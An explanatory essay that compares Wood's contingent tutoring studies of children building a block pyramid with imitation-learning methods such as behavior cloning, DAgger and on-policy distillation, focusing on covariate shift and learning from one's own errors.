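# Contingent tutoring and off-policy demonstrations in imitation learning

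## Three kinds of material a learner can study

Contingent tutoring is one-to-one teaching in which the tutor adjusts their help based on how the learner just did. Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill by copying an expert's behavior. Engineers have used it to steer cars and fly helicopters, and the language models behind chatbots learn in much the same way from human-written text.

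Teachers and engineers can both show a learner a finished performance, or let the learner try and then correct the attempt. Recordings are more practical, since one recording serves any number of learners, while a tutor has to be there for every attempt. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) observes that access to an expert during training is often costly or infeasible, and that learning from records remains a dominant practice. The dispute is over whether the learner loses anything by studying recordings instead of being corrected.

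### Twenty-one wooden blocks

In the 1970s the psychologist David Wood designed a construction toy to study how adults teach children aged three to five. Its 21 blocks, each with one correct place, make a stepped pyramid about nine inches square at the base (Wood, 1986). The pyramid has five levels of four blocks, each level smaller than the one below, and a single block on top. To make a level, the builder joins two blocks so that their half-pegs form a peg, joins the other two so that their half-holes form a hole, and pushes the peg into the hole. Each block also has a quarter of a round peg on its upper face. When all four blocks lie the right way round, the quarters form a whole peg, which fits a hollow in the base of the next level.

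Any peg fits any hole, and any level fits on any other, so a child can make many half-built objects that no competent builder would make. Four-year-olds cannot do the task without help.

Three children have never seen the toy. One watches an expert build the pyramid from start to finish. This is a *demonstration*, a performance by an expert that does not depend on who is watching.

Another child watches a film of someone else's lesson. In the film, a girl has joined two blocks and is struggling to add a third. Her tutor points to two loose blocks and tells her to make another pair first, which she does. The film is a *corrected-error transcript*, a record of someone else making a mistake and being corrected. Unlike the demonstration, it contains an error, but not one the viewer made.

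The last child has the blocks and a tutor. The child builds two good levels, then puts the larger on top of the smaller, and the tutor responds to that mistake. Teaching in situations that the learner's own actions produced is called *on-policy correction*.

### What the child at the blocks is facing

In machine learning, a *policy* is whatever maps a learner's present situation to its next action. With the toy, the situation (or "state") is the half-built pyramid and the loose blocks, and an action is one join. A tendency to grab the biggest block first is part of a policy, even if the child couldn't explain it. The *horizon*, written T or H, is the number of actions in one attempt. A faultless pyramid takes 20 joins: three within each of the five levels, four to stack the levels, and one for the top block.

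In this task, unlike in simpler kinds of learning, each action affects the next situation. Someone who misnames the bird in one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a child who has stacked two levels the wrong way round has to go on from there. How often each situation comes up therefore depends on the policy π that the learner acts on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi$ for this distribution of states.

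*Off-policy data* is training data from situations that someone other than the learner produced. The demonstration and the film are therefore both off-policy for the children watching them, no matter how many mistakes the film contains. The label depends on who is learning, since the same tutor's remarks were on-policy correction for the girl on the screen. "Off-policy" also doesn't mean "recorded". Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use "offline" for learning from a fixed collection. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a record of the learner's own earlier attempt was on-policy when it was made but becomes outdated as the learner changes.

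*Covariate shift* is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The child who watched the expert saw about twenty half-built pyramids, all correct. When that child builds alone and makes one bad join, the result is a situation the expert never faced. The expert had no reason to take levels apart, so the demonstration didn't show how to do it.

The shift can also happen without a mistake, when a learner leaves the expert's example by taking a different but valid route. In *The Why?*, a keynote address to reading teachers, Wood mentions that some children build from the corners outwards and reach solutions he had never envisaged when he designed the task.

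One formula covers all three kinds of material. Apart from a weighting term, Song and Zheng write the goal of training as making this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\Big[D\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here q is the teacher's advice in situation s, π is what the learner would do there, and D measures how far the two disagree. The formula averages this disagreement over $d_\mu$, the distribution of situations produced by a policy μ. If μ is the expert's policy, the learner is studying demonstrations, usually through *behavior cloning*, which is supervised training to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. If μ is another learner's policy, the learner is studying corrected-error transcripts. The average covers the situations this learner actually gets into only if μ is its own current policy. Covariate shift is the gap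 between $d_\mu$ and $d_\pi$.

### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its situation is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its horizon is the length of the answer, which can be very long. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used full-precision models as a reference, and on one set of competition mathematics problems these wrote about 3,200 tokens per answer, against 20 joins for the pyramid. Someone building the pyramid can take a block off again, but the model cannot remove a token. A wrong figure stays in the text from which the model must continue, and the most it can do is write a correction afterwards.

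A demonstration for a language model is a text by a person or a stronger model, such as a correct worked solution. The model learns to predict each token of that text from the tokens before it, which are always the author's. Researchers call this "teacher forcing" because, as *Generalization in Generation* (2019) explains, the author's words replace the model's own predictions. When the model is used, it must continue its own text instead, and the resulting covariate shift is called *exposure bias*. The children who start from the corners face the same problem. Chen and colleagues note that even a plausible alternative token can lead a model into a context that its training didn't cover.

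*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of a corrected-error transcript in this medium. The task is to multiply 1234 by 5678 step by step. In the clean solution, one line adds 9,872 to 86,380 and gets 96,252. In the altered version, a program has inserted a carrying error, so the line gives 106,252. This is followed by a line stating that there is a mistake, then a line that repeats the addition correctly. The model is trained to produce these last two lines, but not the error. Like the girl in the film, the program supplies errors that are not the learner's.

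On-policy correction starts from text that the model wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model answers a question and a teacher model scores the answer token by token. The essay *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares copying a teacher's answers to watching a grandmaster play chess. The moves are very strong, but the grandmaster makes them in positions that a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is closer to having a teacher grade every move of the novice's own game.

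A learner studying its own situations also needs advice that suits them. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes an earlier method that fed the model some of its own words during training but still took the correct answers from the original sentence. If the sentence was "I took a long walk" and the model had written "I took a walk", the method taught it to write "walk" again. A tutor would make the same mistake by reading out the expert's sixth step to a child whose fifth step had gone wrong.

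| Material | With the pyramid | With a language model | Who produced the situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | An expert builds while the child watches | A correct worked solution | The expert |
| Corrected-error transcript | A film of another child's lesson | A solution with a planted error and its repair | Another learner, or a program |
| On-policy correction | A tutor responds to the child's own building | A teacher model scores the student's own text | The learner |

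### Where help lands, and how much of it there is

The word "contingent" covers both the amount of support a tutor gives and its timing, and a tutor could get one right but not the other. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, sum up scaffolding, a common name for this style of teaching, as "the right instructional support at the right moment in time".

In his keynote, Wood distinguishes how to support the learner's activity, what to focus on next, and if and when to intervene. He ranks kinds of support by how much of the next step the tutor takes over. The lowest level is a general remark such as "You have a go". Then come a specific verbal hint, a hint with pointing, and preparing the next action so that the child has only to complete it. At the highest level, the tutor does the step. Under Wood's contingent shift rule, the tutor moves up this scale to more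 specific help after the learner fails, and down to less specific help after the learner succeeds.

How much help a tutor gives is separate from whose error the help addresses. When the child puts a larger level on top of a smaller one, a tutor who murmurs "I'm not sure about that" gives very little help, and a tutor who lifts the level off and restacks the pair gives a great deal, but both are responding to the child's own error. The tutor in the film could also have done either, but the help would have addressed the girl's error, not the viewer's.

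Machine learning has a similar pair of distinctions. Thinking Machines sorts training methods by whose attempts they use and how dense the feedback is. Copying a teacher's answers is off-policy and dense, because the model gets feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning on final answers is on-policy and sparse, because the model writes a whole solution and is told only whether it succeeded. On-policy distillation is on-policy and dense. Density concerns how much feedback an attempt receives, whereas Wood's levels concern how far the tutor takes over. But in each field, a teacher can change one of its two factors without changing the other.

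For this reason, evidence about how much help to give need not bear on whether to give it on the learner's own attempts. Suppose every child works on their own blocks with a tutor. Half the tutors follow the shift rule, and half choose their level of help at random. If the two groups did equally well, that would count against the rule. It would not show that the children could have done as well by watching a film, because every child had help on their own attempt.

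Comparing a tutored child with a *yoked control*, a participant who receives exactly the material another participant's choices produced, comes closer to answering that question. However, in a film of a contingent lesson, the help is matched to the child on the screen, so neither its amount nor the errors it addresses are matched to the viewer. If the viewer learned less, either mismatch might be the reason.

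### The two positions

Ross and colleagues argue that a machine learner's own actions create the situations it will have to handle, so somebody should teach it in those situations. Wood takes a similar view, in spirit, of teaching struggling children. Foster and colleagues argue instead that a machine learner able to copy the expert can get what it needs from enough good recordings, so correcting its own attempts need not add anything. Research on *vicarious learning* (learning by watching or reading another person's lesson) raises the same possibility for people.

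The disagreement is still live. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) asks under what conditions training on a teacher's text can keep up with training on the student's own, exposure bias notwithstanding. The two sides part on several questions:

- How often does a learner that has studied only recordings leave the ground they cover? A good enough copyist may seldom do so, and then advice about what lies beyond is worth little. A long horizon gives more chances to stray.
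- What does straying cost? A child can undo a bad join in seconds. A wrong figure early in a long calculation may spoil every line after it.
- Can the learner carry what it knows into situations it has not seen? *Generalization in Generation* argues that exposure bias is really a failure to generalize. If so, training on the learner's own errors is only one possible remedy.
- Will other people's errors do instead? This matters most for corrected-error transcripts, which show how to recover from a mistake but perhaps not from the mistakes this learner makes.
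- Is the expert any good away from the expert's own path? Song and Zheng warn that a capable teacher can mislead after a student's erroneous beginning. Someone who has only ever built the pyramid correctly may be a poor guide to rescuing one that has gone wrong.

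## Why tutors fit their help to the learner's errors

The idea of scaffolding comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), which describes how one tutor taught 30 children aged three, four and five to build the pyramid. She let each child do as much as possible alone. When a child needed help, she tried words first and used her hands only if words weren't enough. She chose her next step based on whether the child had just succeeded or failed.

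Coggle's student notes, *child psychology topic 4*, give the results by age. Of the 15 joins in the five levels, five-year-olds made more than three-quarters without help, four-year-olds half, and three-year-olds a tenth. The three-year-olds usually rejected the tutor's suggestions, especially spoken ones, while the older children hardly ever did. When the tutor showed children what to do, they succeeded 40% of the time at age three, 63% at four and 80% at five. When she only told them, they succeeded 18%, 40% and 57% of the time. Spoken help therefore worked about three times as often for five-year-olds as for three-year-olds, and a tutor who gave every child the same help would have misjudged most of them.

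Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the paper was descriptive and relied on a single tutor. There was no comparison group taught in another way, so the results could not show that the tutor's method was better. The paper's lasting contribution was a vocabulary. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, quotes its definition of scaffolding as help that lets a child reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor handles the parts of the task that are out of reach, and the child concentrates on the rest. A child who has understood how the steps fit together should then need less help with the next pyramid.

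Wood, Bruner and Ross gave scaffolding six functions:

- Recruitment: getting the child interested in the task.
- Reducing degrees of freedom: cutting down the choices. Some mothers who taught the pyramid rested a hand over a block to hide it until it was useful.
- Maintaining direction: keeping the child working towards the goal.
- Marking critical features: drawing attention to what matters, such as a block being too small for its place.
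- Controlling frustration.
- Demonstration: showing an idealized version of the solution.

A film can demonstrate and can point out what matters. It can't cover the wrong block just as a particular child reaches for it.

### Recognizing the answer before being able to produce it

The 1976 paper also held that a learner must be able to recognize a solution before producing it. *Aspects of teaching and learning* (Wood, 1986) gives some evidence from three-year-olds who had seen four blocks joined into a square. They usually tried to make the same thing. If the result looked wrong, they took it apart and tried again, but they almost never took apart one that looked right. Spoken instructions had a similar effect. Children told to put the four biggest blocks together never chose the smallest and usually tried to fit pegs into holes, but teaching by words alone didn't work.

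In Wood's theory, watching an expert therefore gives the child a goal and a standard for judging attempts, but not the skill to meet that standard. Young children also tend to think they can do what they have just seen. Wood regards this overconfidence as useful because it leads them to try the task and reach the point where they need help.

Wood argues for waiting until the child makes an error partly because a novice can take in and remember only a little of an unfamiliar situation, so a lesson that covers everything overwhelms them. A child who has just failed to join two blocks is already pursuing a goal and looking at the relevant blocks, and the tutor can see from the failure which part of the task is too hard. Too little help at that moment leaves the child defeated, while too much bores the child and keeps the tutor from finding out what they could have done alone.

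### Five levels and one rule

In a study published in 1975, Wood and Middleton asked mothers to teach their four-year-olds, in any way they liked, to build the pyramid. The mothers knew that the children would then have to build it alone. To compare the mothers' teaching styles, the researchers rated each instruction on Wood's five-level scale of help. The examples here come from Wood's account.

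| Level | What the tutor does | Example | What is left to the child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives a general prompt | "Now you make something" | Choosing a goal, finding the blocks, joining them |
| 2 | Gives a specific verbal instruction | "Get four big blocks" | Finding the blocks and acting on the instruction |
| 3 | Also indicates the material | Points to the blocks needed | Working out how they fit |
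| 4 | Prepares the next action | Turns two pairs so that the hole faces the peg | Pushing them together |
| 5 | Demonstrates | Joins the two pairs | Watching |

Wood's later keynote describes level 4 slightly differently, as a choice between two alternatives ("Is it A or is it B?"), which suits subjects that don't involve turning blocks. At level 5 the tutor demonstrates in the everyday sense, but on the child's own half-built pyramid, so the demonstration still counts as on-policy correction.

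Wood counted a tutor's response as contingent if it followed the shift rule (more help after failure, less after success), and as non-contingent if the tutor gave help at the wrong level or gave none after a failure. The children who later built the most on their own were those whose mothers had followed the rule most often.

In an invented lesson of nine moves, a child has the 21 loose blocks and a tutor who changes the level of help one step at a time.

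| Move | Level | The tutor | The child | Why the level changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Says "Now you make something" | Joins a big block to a small one | Failure, so up to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Asks for the four biggest blocks | Collects them | Success, so down to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Says "You have a go" | Joins two, then tries to force a third onto the pair | Failure, so up to 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Suggests making another pair first | Tries the third block on the pair again | Failure, so up to 3 |
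| 5 | 3 | Repeats this and points to the two loose blocks | Joins them the wrong way round, so the half-holes don't meet | Failure, so up to 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Separates them, turns them the right way and holds them close | Pushes them together | Success, so down to 3 |
| 7 | 3 | Says the pairs go together and points to the peg and the hole | Pushes the peg in, finishing the bottom level | Success, so down to 2 |
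| 8 | 2 | Suggests finding the next biggest blocks | Collects all four | Success, so down to 1 |
| 9 | 1 | Says "Your turn" | Makes two pairs and joins them | Success, so the tutor sits back |

If the child had failed at move 6, the tutor would have joined the blocks herself. Moves 5 and 7 are both at level 3, but the tutor is adding help at move 5 and withdrawing it at move 7. The rule uses only the level of the last hint and whether that hint worked, not the child's age or how hard the step is.

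In his keynote, Wood says that a good tutor treats each move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs. At move 4, the tutor guesses that the child can find and join another pair and only needs to be told to do it now. The child's response doesn't support this guess, so at move 5 the tutor points to the blocks. The child now picks the right ones but joins them wrongly, which suggests that the remaining difficulty is how to orient them, and the tutor addresses this at move 6. An expert who built the whole pyramid in front of the child would also have shown the correct join, but would not have learned which part of it the child found hard.

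### How, what and when

The shift rule determines only how much help to give, which Wood calls *instructional contingency*. The rule is hard to follow because the tutor has to remember what she said last time while watching what the child is doing. Wood finds that tutors often break it without noticing. When a hint fails, they repeat it with more detail, which obscures the point.

*Domain contingency* concerns what to work on next. Learners can't use feedback if they are unsure about so many things that they can't tell what it refers to, so each new task should build on solid earlier success. The tutor also has to decide whose plan to follow. Suppose she suggests making a second pair and the child starts sorting the blocks by size instead, which is useful but not what she asked for. She could treat this as a failure and move up a level, or drop her plan and help with the sorting. Wood recommends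 following the child unless one skill has to come before the other, though he admits that switching goals in the middle of an exchange is very difficult.

*Temporal contingency* concerns whether and when to step in. At move 3, the tutor could have waited to see whether the child would discover that the third block wouldn't go on. Wood thought this decision was fairly straightforward until he tried to program it. A person can often see whether a silent child is thinking or lost, but a computer detects only the silence. All the commercial tutoring programs he found stepped in after a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts.

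### The rule as a computer program

David and Heather Wood built a tutor that avoids the timing problem by leaving the timing to the pupil. Their program, QUADRATIC, teaches how $(x+n)^2$ expands without teaching a rule for expanding brackets. Pupils extend the sides of a square from $x$ to $x+n$ and match the parts of the new square to the terms $x^2$, $2nx$ and $n^2$. They then choose their own numbers and letters.

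Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, describe five levels of hint, from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step. The feedback is automatic, and anything more specific comes only on request. If $\ell$ is the level of the last hint, the next one is

$$\ell_{\text{next}}=\begin{cases}\ell-1 & \text{after a successful move}\\ \ell+1 & \text{after a further request for help}\end{cases}$$

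within the limits of the scale. A pupil who succeeds after a level 3 hint will get level 2 next time, and one who asks again instead will get level 4. An error on its own brings only the message that the move was wrong. This is an important difference from the pyramid, where the tutor responds to failure whether or not the child asks for help. QUADRATIC also sets everyone the same sequence of problems, so it has instructional contingency but no domain contingency.

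The study involved 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 from two schools. Each had two sessions of 30 to 50 minutes, a day apart. They tried to expand $(x+n)^2$ on paper before and after each session and again about four weeks later, scoring one point for each of five elements they got right. An earlier algebra test divided them into 22 stronger and 20 weaker pupils.

Weaker pupils made 16 errors on average, against 8 for stronger pupils. They corrected an error on the next move 33% of the time, while stronger pupils did so 59% of the time. They also asked for help after only 11% of their errors, against 27% for stronger pupils, excluding those who made almost no errors that they didn't correct themselves. So the pupils who most needed help after a mistake were the least likely to ask for it. In both groups, the chance of success after a hint was about 60%, so the weaker pupils' reluctance to ask wasn't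 because the hints suited them less.

Errors and help-seeking also had different relations to learning in the two groups. The Woods adjusted statistically for prior knowledge and then correlated each pupil's behavior with their average score on the later tests:

| Behavior during the sessions | Weaker pupils | Stronger pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of errors | −0.51 | 0.04 |
| Tendency to ask for help rather than risk an error | 0.52 | −0.22 |
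| Time taken before asking for help | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Weaker pupils who made more errors learned less, and those who tended to ask for help instead learned more. Among stronger pupils, errors made no difference, and those who waited longer before asking learned more. Wood and Wood suggest that help keeps a weaker pupil from getting more confused, and that a stronger pupil who waits may be explaining the problem to themselves. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for the tendency to ask for help and just short of significance for errors. For waiting time, it could easily be due to chance.

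Individual pupils didn't always fit the pattern. Hazel, one of the weaker pupils, asked for help continually, even on the simplest tasks, and made only one slip. She made one of the largest gains, although her requests looked like a way of avoiding work. Max, also in the weaker group, asked for help quite often too, but he once made 13 errors in a row, repeatedly abandoned a problem, and learned little.

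### Why correlations can't show that the rule works

In his keynote, Wood takes the benefit of asking for help as a sign that "our helping helped". The correlations can't establish that, and they are even weaker evidence about the shift rule, because every pupil who used QUADRATIC got hints under the same rule. If the program had picked its hint levels at random, pupils who asked for help might still have learned more than pupils who guessed. Some classmates took the algebra test without using the program, but comparing the two groups could show at most that the tutoring as a whole was useful.

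Pupils who worked faster scored somewhat higher on the later tests, but they were mostly those who already knew more algebra. Once the Woods adjusted for this prior knowledge, slower work went with better results. The adjustment removes only what the algebra test measured. Pupils who ask for help may also be more patient or more interested, and would then have learned more from almost any tutor. The groups were also small, and with 20 pupils a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

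Results from a later program, DATA, cast doubt on the finding that weaker pupils are worse at asking for help. DATA teaches arithmetic. It assesses each child and then sets problems at that child's level. Low scorers using DATA were just as likely as high scorers to ask for help and to correct themselves. Wood hadn't expected this. His explanation is that when everyone gets the same problems, those who know less are in effect doing harder ones. QUADRATIC's weaker pupils may therefore have seemed poor judges of their own needs only because the algebra was too hard for them.

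The study of mothers has a similar weakness. Contingent teaching may have helped the children learn, but some children may also have been easier to teach contingently because they stayed with the task and showed clearly when they were stuck, and these children might have done well anyway. Wood himself stresses how much a child's temperament may affect the way adults teach. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that randomly assigns which children get contingent help. Wood's group ran one with the pyramid in 1978 and found that the rule worked, but Smit and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2025.

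### An ideal that few tutors reach

Critics objected that contingent tutoring is rare in daily life, and Wood agrees. He calls it an ideal that is almost impossible to achieve. Even a tutor his group had trained to follow the rule did so only about 85% of the time according to Wood, and 70% according to Smit and colleagues.

Adults find it hard to hold back when they teach, and children develop this ability with age. Ronfard and Corriveau (2016) cite a 1995 study by Wood's group in which 24% of five-year-olds and 68% of seven-year-olds adjusted their help when teaching. In his keynote, Wood describes a six-year-old girl helping a boy who counted a ten-pence coin as one. She picked up the coin, said that this was ten, and slowly counted on from it. On a later turn he did the same without help, and the next day he could do it alone. Wood admired how she got him started and then let him continue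 by himself. But the researchers had chosen children who were just about to grasp the idea, and most of the other young helpers were much less skilled.

Wood had earlier been more hopeful about homes than about schools, because parents have two advantages over a teacher with a whole class. Recordings of three-year-olds with their parents showed that the child started 70% of their exchanges, so the parent usually had a question or a project to respond to. The parent also knew enough about the child to guess what lay behind it.

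If good contingent tutoring is so rare, people must learn most things without it, as Wood grants. He says that if he were designing a species that had to collaborate to survive, he wouldn't make it "so brittle" that it could learn only with something like the best possible tutoring. Some children in his early studies made extraordinary progress although their teaching was far from contingent. He still maintains that contingency matters when learners are struggling, which everyone does some of the time and some people do most of the time. On this view, an able child with an easy task may learn just as much from watching someone else, and a benefit from contingent tutoring is most likely to show up among learners who are failing without it.

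## Why imitation-learning researchers correct the learner's own mistakes

Wood wants tutors to wait for an error because a novice can notice and remember only so much. Imitation-learning researchers give similar advice because one wrong action can take a program into a situation the expert never met. The program can then fail at the task even if it copies the expert almost perfectly in every situation the expert did meet.

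The problem came up in early work on self-driving vehicles. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau drove a car while a computer recorded coarse camera images and his steering angles, and a small neural network learned to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a program that learns to steer a video-game car in the same way. The program predicts the human driver's steering about as well on new images as on its training images, so it hasn't just memorized the data. Yet the car soon leaves the road, even when the program has trained on a very large amount of driving. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the lane, and the view no longer resembles most of the training images. The next prediction is then more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts closer to the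 edge.

### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the horizon T. To see why, suppose that a learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step, as long as it is still in situations the expert would meet. Suppose also that it never recovers from its first error, so that this step and all later ones are lost. The first error falls on step t with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs $T-t+1$ steps. The average number of steps lost is therefore

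$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;=\;T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{T}\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

Since $(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ is never more than 1, this is at most $\varepsilon(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is of order $T^2\varepsilon$. If the learner recovers at once, each error affects one step, and the average loss is $T\varepsilon$.

In a 100-step task, a learner with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step completes about 90.5% of attempts without an error. If it never recovers from an error, the other 9.5% of attempts lose 51 steps each on average, because the first error is about equally likely to come early or late. The average loss over all attempts is 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 steps for a learner that has the same error rate but recovers at once.

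| Steps in the task | Average steps lost if the first error ruins the rest | Average steps lost if the learner recovers at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 3,200 | 2,242 | 3.2 |

All rows use an error rate of 0.001. Twenty steps is the length of Wood's pyramid, and 3,200 is about the length of a language model's answer to a competition mathematics problem. The learner that never recovers loses nearly four times as much on a 200-step task as on a 100-step one. The growth slows on very long tasks only because a learner can't lose more steps than the task has.

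The published result is more general. Let J(π) be the total cost of an attempt under policy π, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let π\* be the expert. If the learner errs at rate ε in the expert's situations, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

For the 100-step task, this bound allows an extra cost of up to 10, about twice the exact figure, because it is a simpler expression than the sum. The bound includes no information about how the learner behaves away from the expert's path, so it has to allow for the worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which the loss does grow this way. In the example, a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output, but in training it was always given the correct previous item. For 100 steps and the same error rate, his formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes.

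The quadratic growth in error is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues argue that cloning can often avoid it by using log loss, which scores the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. The calculation still shows that lowering ε helps and that teaching the learner to recover from its mistakes does too, but demonstrations by an expert who never strays contain no examples of recovery.

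### Letting the learner drive

Ross and Bagnell had earlier proposed training a separate policy for every step. The first policy copies the expert's opening action. It then takes step 1, the expert takes over, and a second policy learns from what the expert does at step 2. Each later policy trains on situations that the policies before it produced. The expected loss grows in proportion to T, the number of steps, if the expert can recover from the learner's errors. But a hundred-step task needs a hundred policies, trained one after another, and many tasks have no fixed length.

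DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, needs only one policy at a time. For a racing game it works like this:

1. The expert drives a lap. The program stores each image with the expert's steering and trains a policy on these pairs, which is ordinary behavior cloning.
2. The expert and the newest policy share control of another lap. At each step, the expert's action takes effect with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
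3. The expert labels every image from that lap with the steering they would have chosen. These labels go into the data even where the learner's action took effect.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.
6. After N rounds, it keeps the policy that performs best on a separate check.

Suppose the kart drifts towards the left edge and the learner steers straight on. The expert labels that moment with a sharp right. The label doesn't steer the kart, so the kart may still go over the edge, but the next policy trains on an example of what to do there. It also trains on the old data, so it still learns how to drive in the middle of the road.

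In round i, the policy that controls the kart is

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\,\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner. Normally $\beta_1=1$, so the expert drives the first lap alone. In the simplest version β then drops straight to 0. It can also shrink gradually, as $\beta_i=p^{\,i-1}$. With p = 0.5, the expert's share of the driving is 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. With p = 0.9 it is still 13.5% in round 20. A gradual handover has the advantage that the first policies, which are poor, don't fill the data with situations that a better policy would never reach. But the average of β over the rounds has to approach zero. Otherwise the training situations would always be partly the expert's.

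### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger's guarantee comes from a branch of mathematics called online learning. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, then finds out how well it did on a new batch of situations. The learner's *regret* is its average error over all rounds so far, minus the average error of the single fixed policy that would have done best on the same batches. A method is *no-regret* if its regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue, however the batches vary. Such a method may still make many errors, but in the long run it does about as well as if it had seen all the batches in advance and chosen one policy for them.

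In DAgger, each batch consists of situations that the current policy got itself into (once β has reached zero). Write $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ for policy i's error on its own batch, $\varepsilon_N$ for the average error of the best fixed policy, and $\gamma_N$ for the regret. Then

$$\min_i\,\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

At least one policy must have an error rate no higher than the average, which approaches $\varepsilon_N$. So DAgger must produce a policy with a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. Behavior cloning doesn't guarantee this, because it measures error in the situations the expert encounters. The good policy may not be the last one, so DAgger checks them all at the end.

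To turn an error rate into a cost, Ross and colleagues introduce a number u. This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. Imagine an attempt in which the learner takes the first few steps and the expert finishes. Letting the learner take one more step before the handover changes nothing if it agrees with the expert, and costs at most u if it doesn't. Adding up these changes over all T steps gives

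$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T, and the number of rounds is roughly in proportion to uT. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the middle term is 0.1 if a mistake costs one step and 0.5 if it costs five. If a mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u is about 100 and the term is 10, the same as for behavior cloning.

The value of correcting a learner's mistakes therefore depends on whether it can recover from them. Lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, compare someone crossing a flat field with someone walking along a cliff. Both may misstep 10% of the time, but the person on the cliff can't recover from a fall, so expert advice about what to do afterwards is worthless. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove this formally in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation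 Learning* by constructing tasks in which a learner that reaches an unfamiliar situation has a good chance of being unable to recover for the rest of the attempt. On these tasks, a learner that can question the expert throughout N attempts does no better, beyond a constant factor, than one that clones N recordings. They add that this is a worst case and that tasks in practice may have more structure.

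The guarantee also requires an expert who can name the right action anywhere the learner goes, including places the expert would never have reached. Later work on language models shows that teachers are not always reliable there. The learner must also be able to copy the expert in all these situations with a single policy. This is harder than copying the expert in the middle of the road, so $\varepsilon_N$ may be larger than the ε of behavior cloning. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes two possible outcomes: either the growing dataset becomes too hard to fit, or some policy matches the teacher over the full task. The proof covers simple learners such as linear predictors, for which retraining on all the data is known to be no-regret. There is no such result for deep neural networks, although the textbook notes that the method often works in cases without a proof.

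### A kart, a plumber and a forest

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so a kart that misses a bend falls off, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A human expert supplied the steering. The learner was very simple. It adjusted the wheel five times a second using a weighted sum of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each method trained for 20 rounds, with one lap, or about 1,000 images, per round.

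With behavior cloning, the kart fell off three or four times a lap, and adding more laps by the expert didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies at random, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. DAgger used no better learner and no more labels than behavior cloning, so the improvement must come from which situations were labeled. The game was a favorable test, because the kart was put back on the track after each fall, which kept any mistake from ruining the rest of the lap.

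The other game was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps through a stage of obstacles, gaps and enemies. The expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the result of every move. The learner saw only features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press. The researchers collected 5,000 situations per round and measured how far Mario got within 60 seconds on stages about 4,250 units long.

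Behavior cloning again stopped improving because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. The learner sometimes jumped too late, got stuck there, and had no example of how to get out. DAgger collected such examples as soon as the learner got stuck. Mario then covered 2,980 units on average when β dropped straight to 0, and 3,030 when it halved each round. The gradual handover may have done slightly better because a learner in sole control spends much of the early rounds stuck at the same wall, repeating the same situation, and an occasional move by the expert frees it. When the expert kept a larger share of control (p = 0.9), the learner improved much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended.

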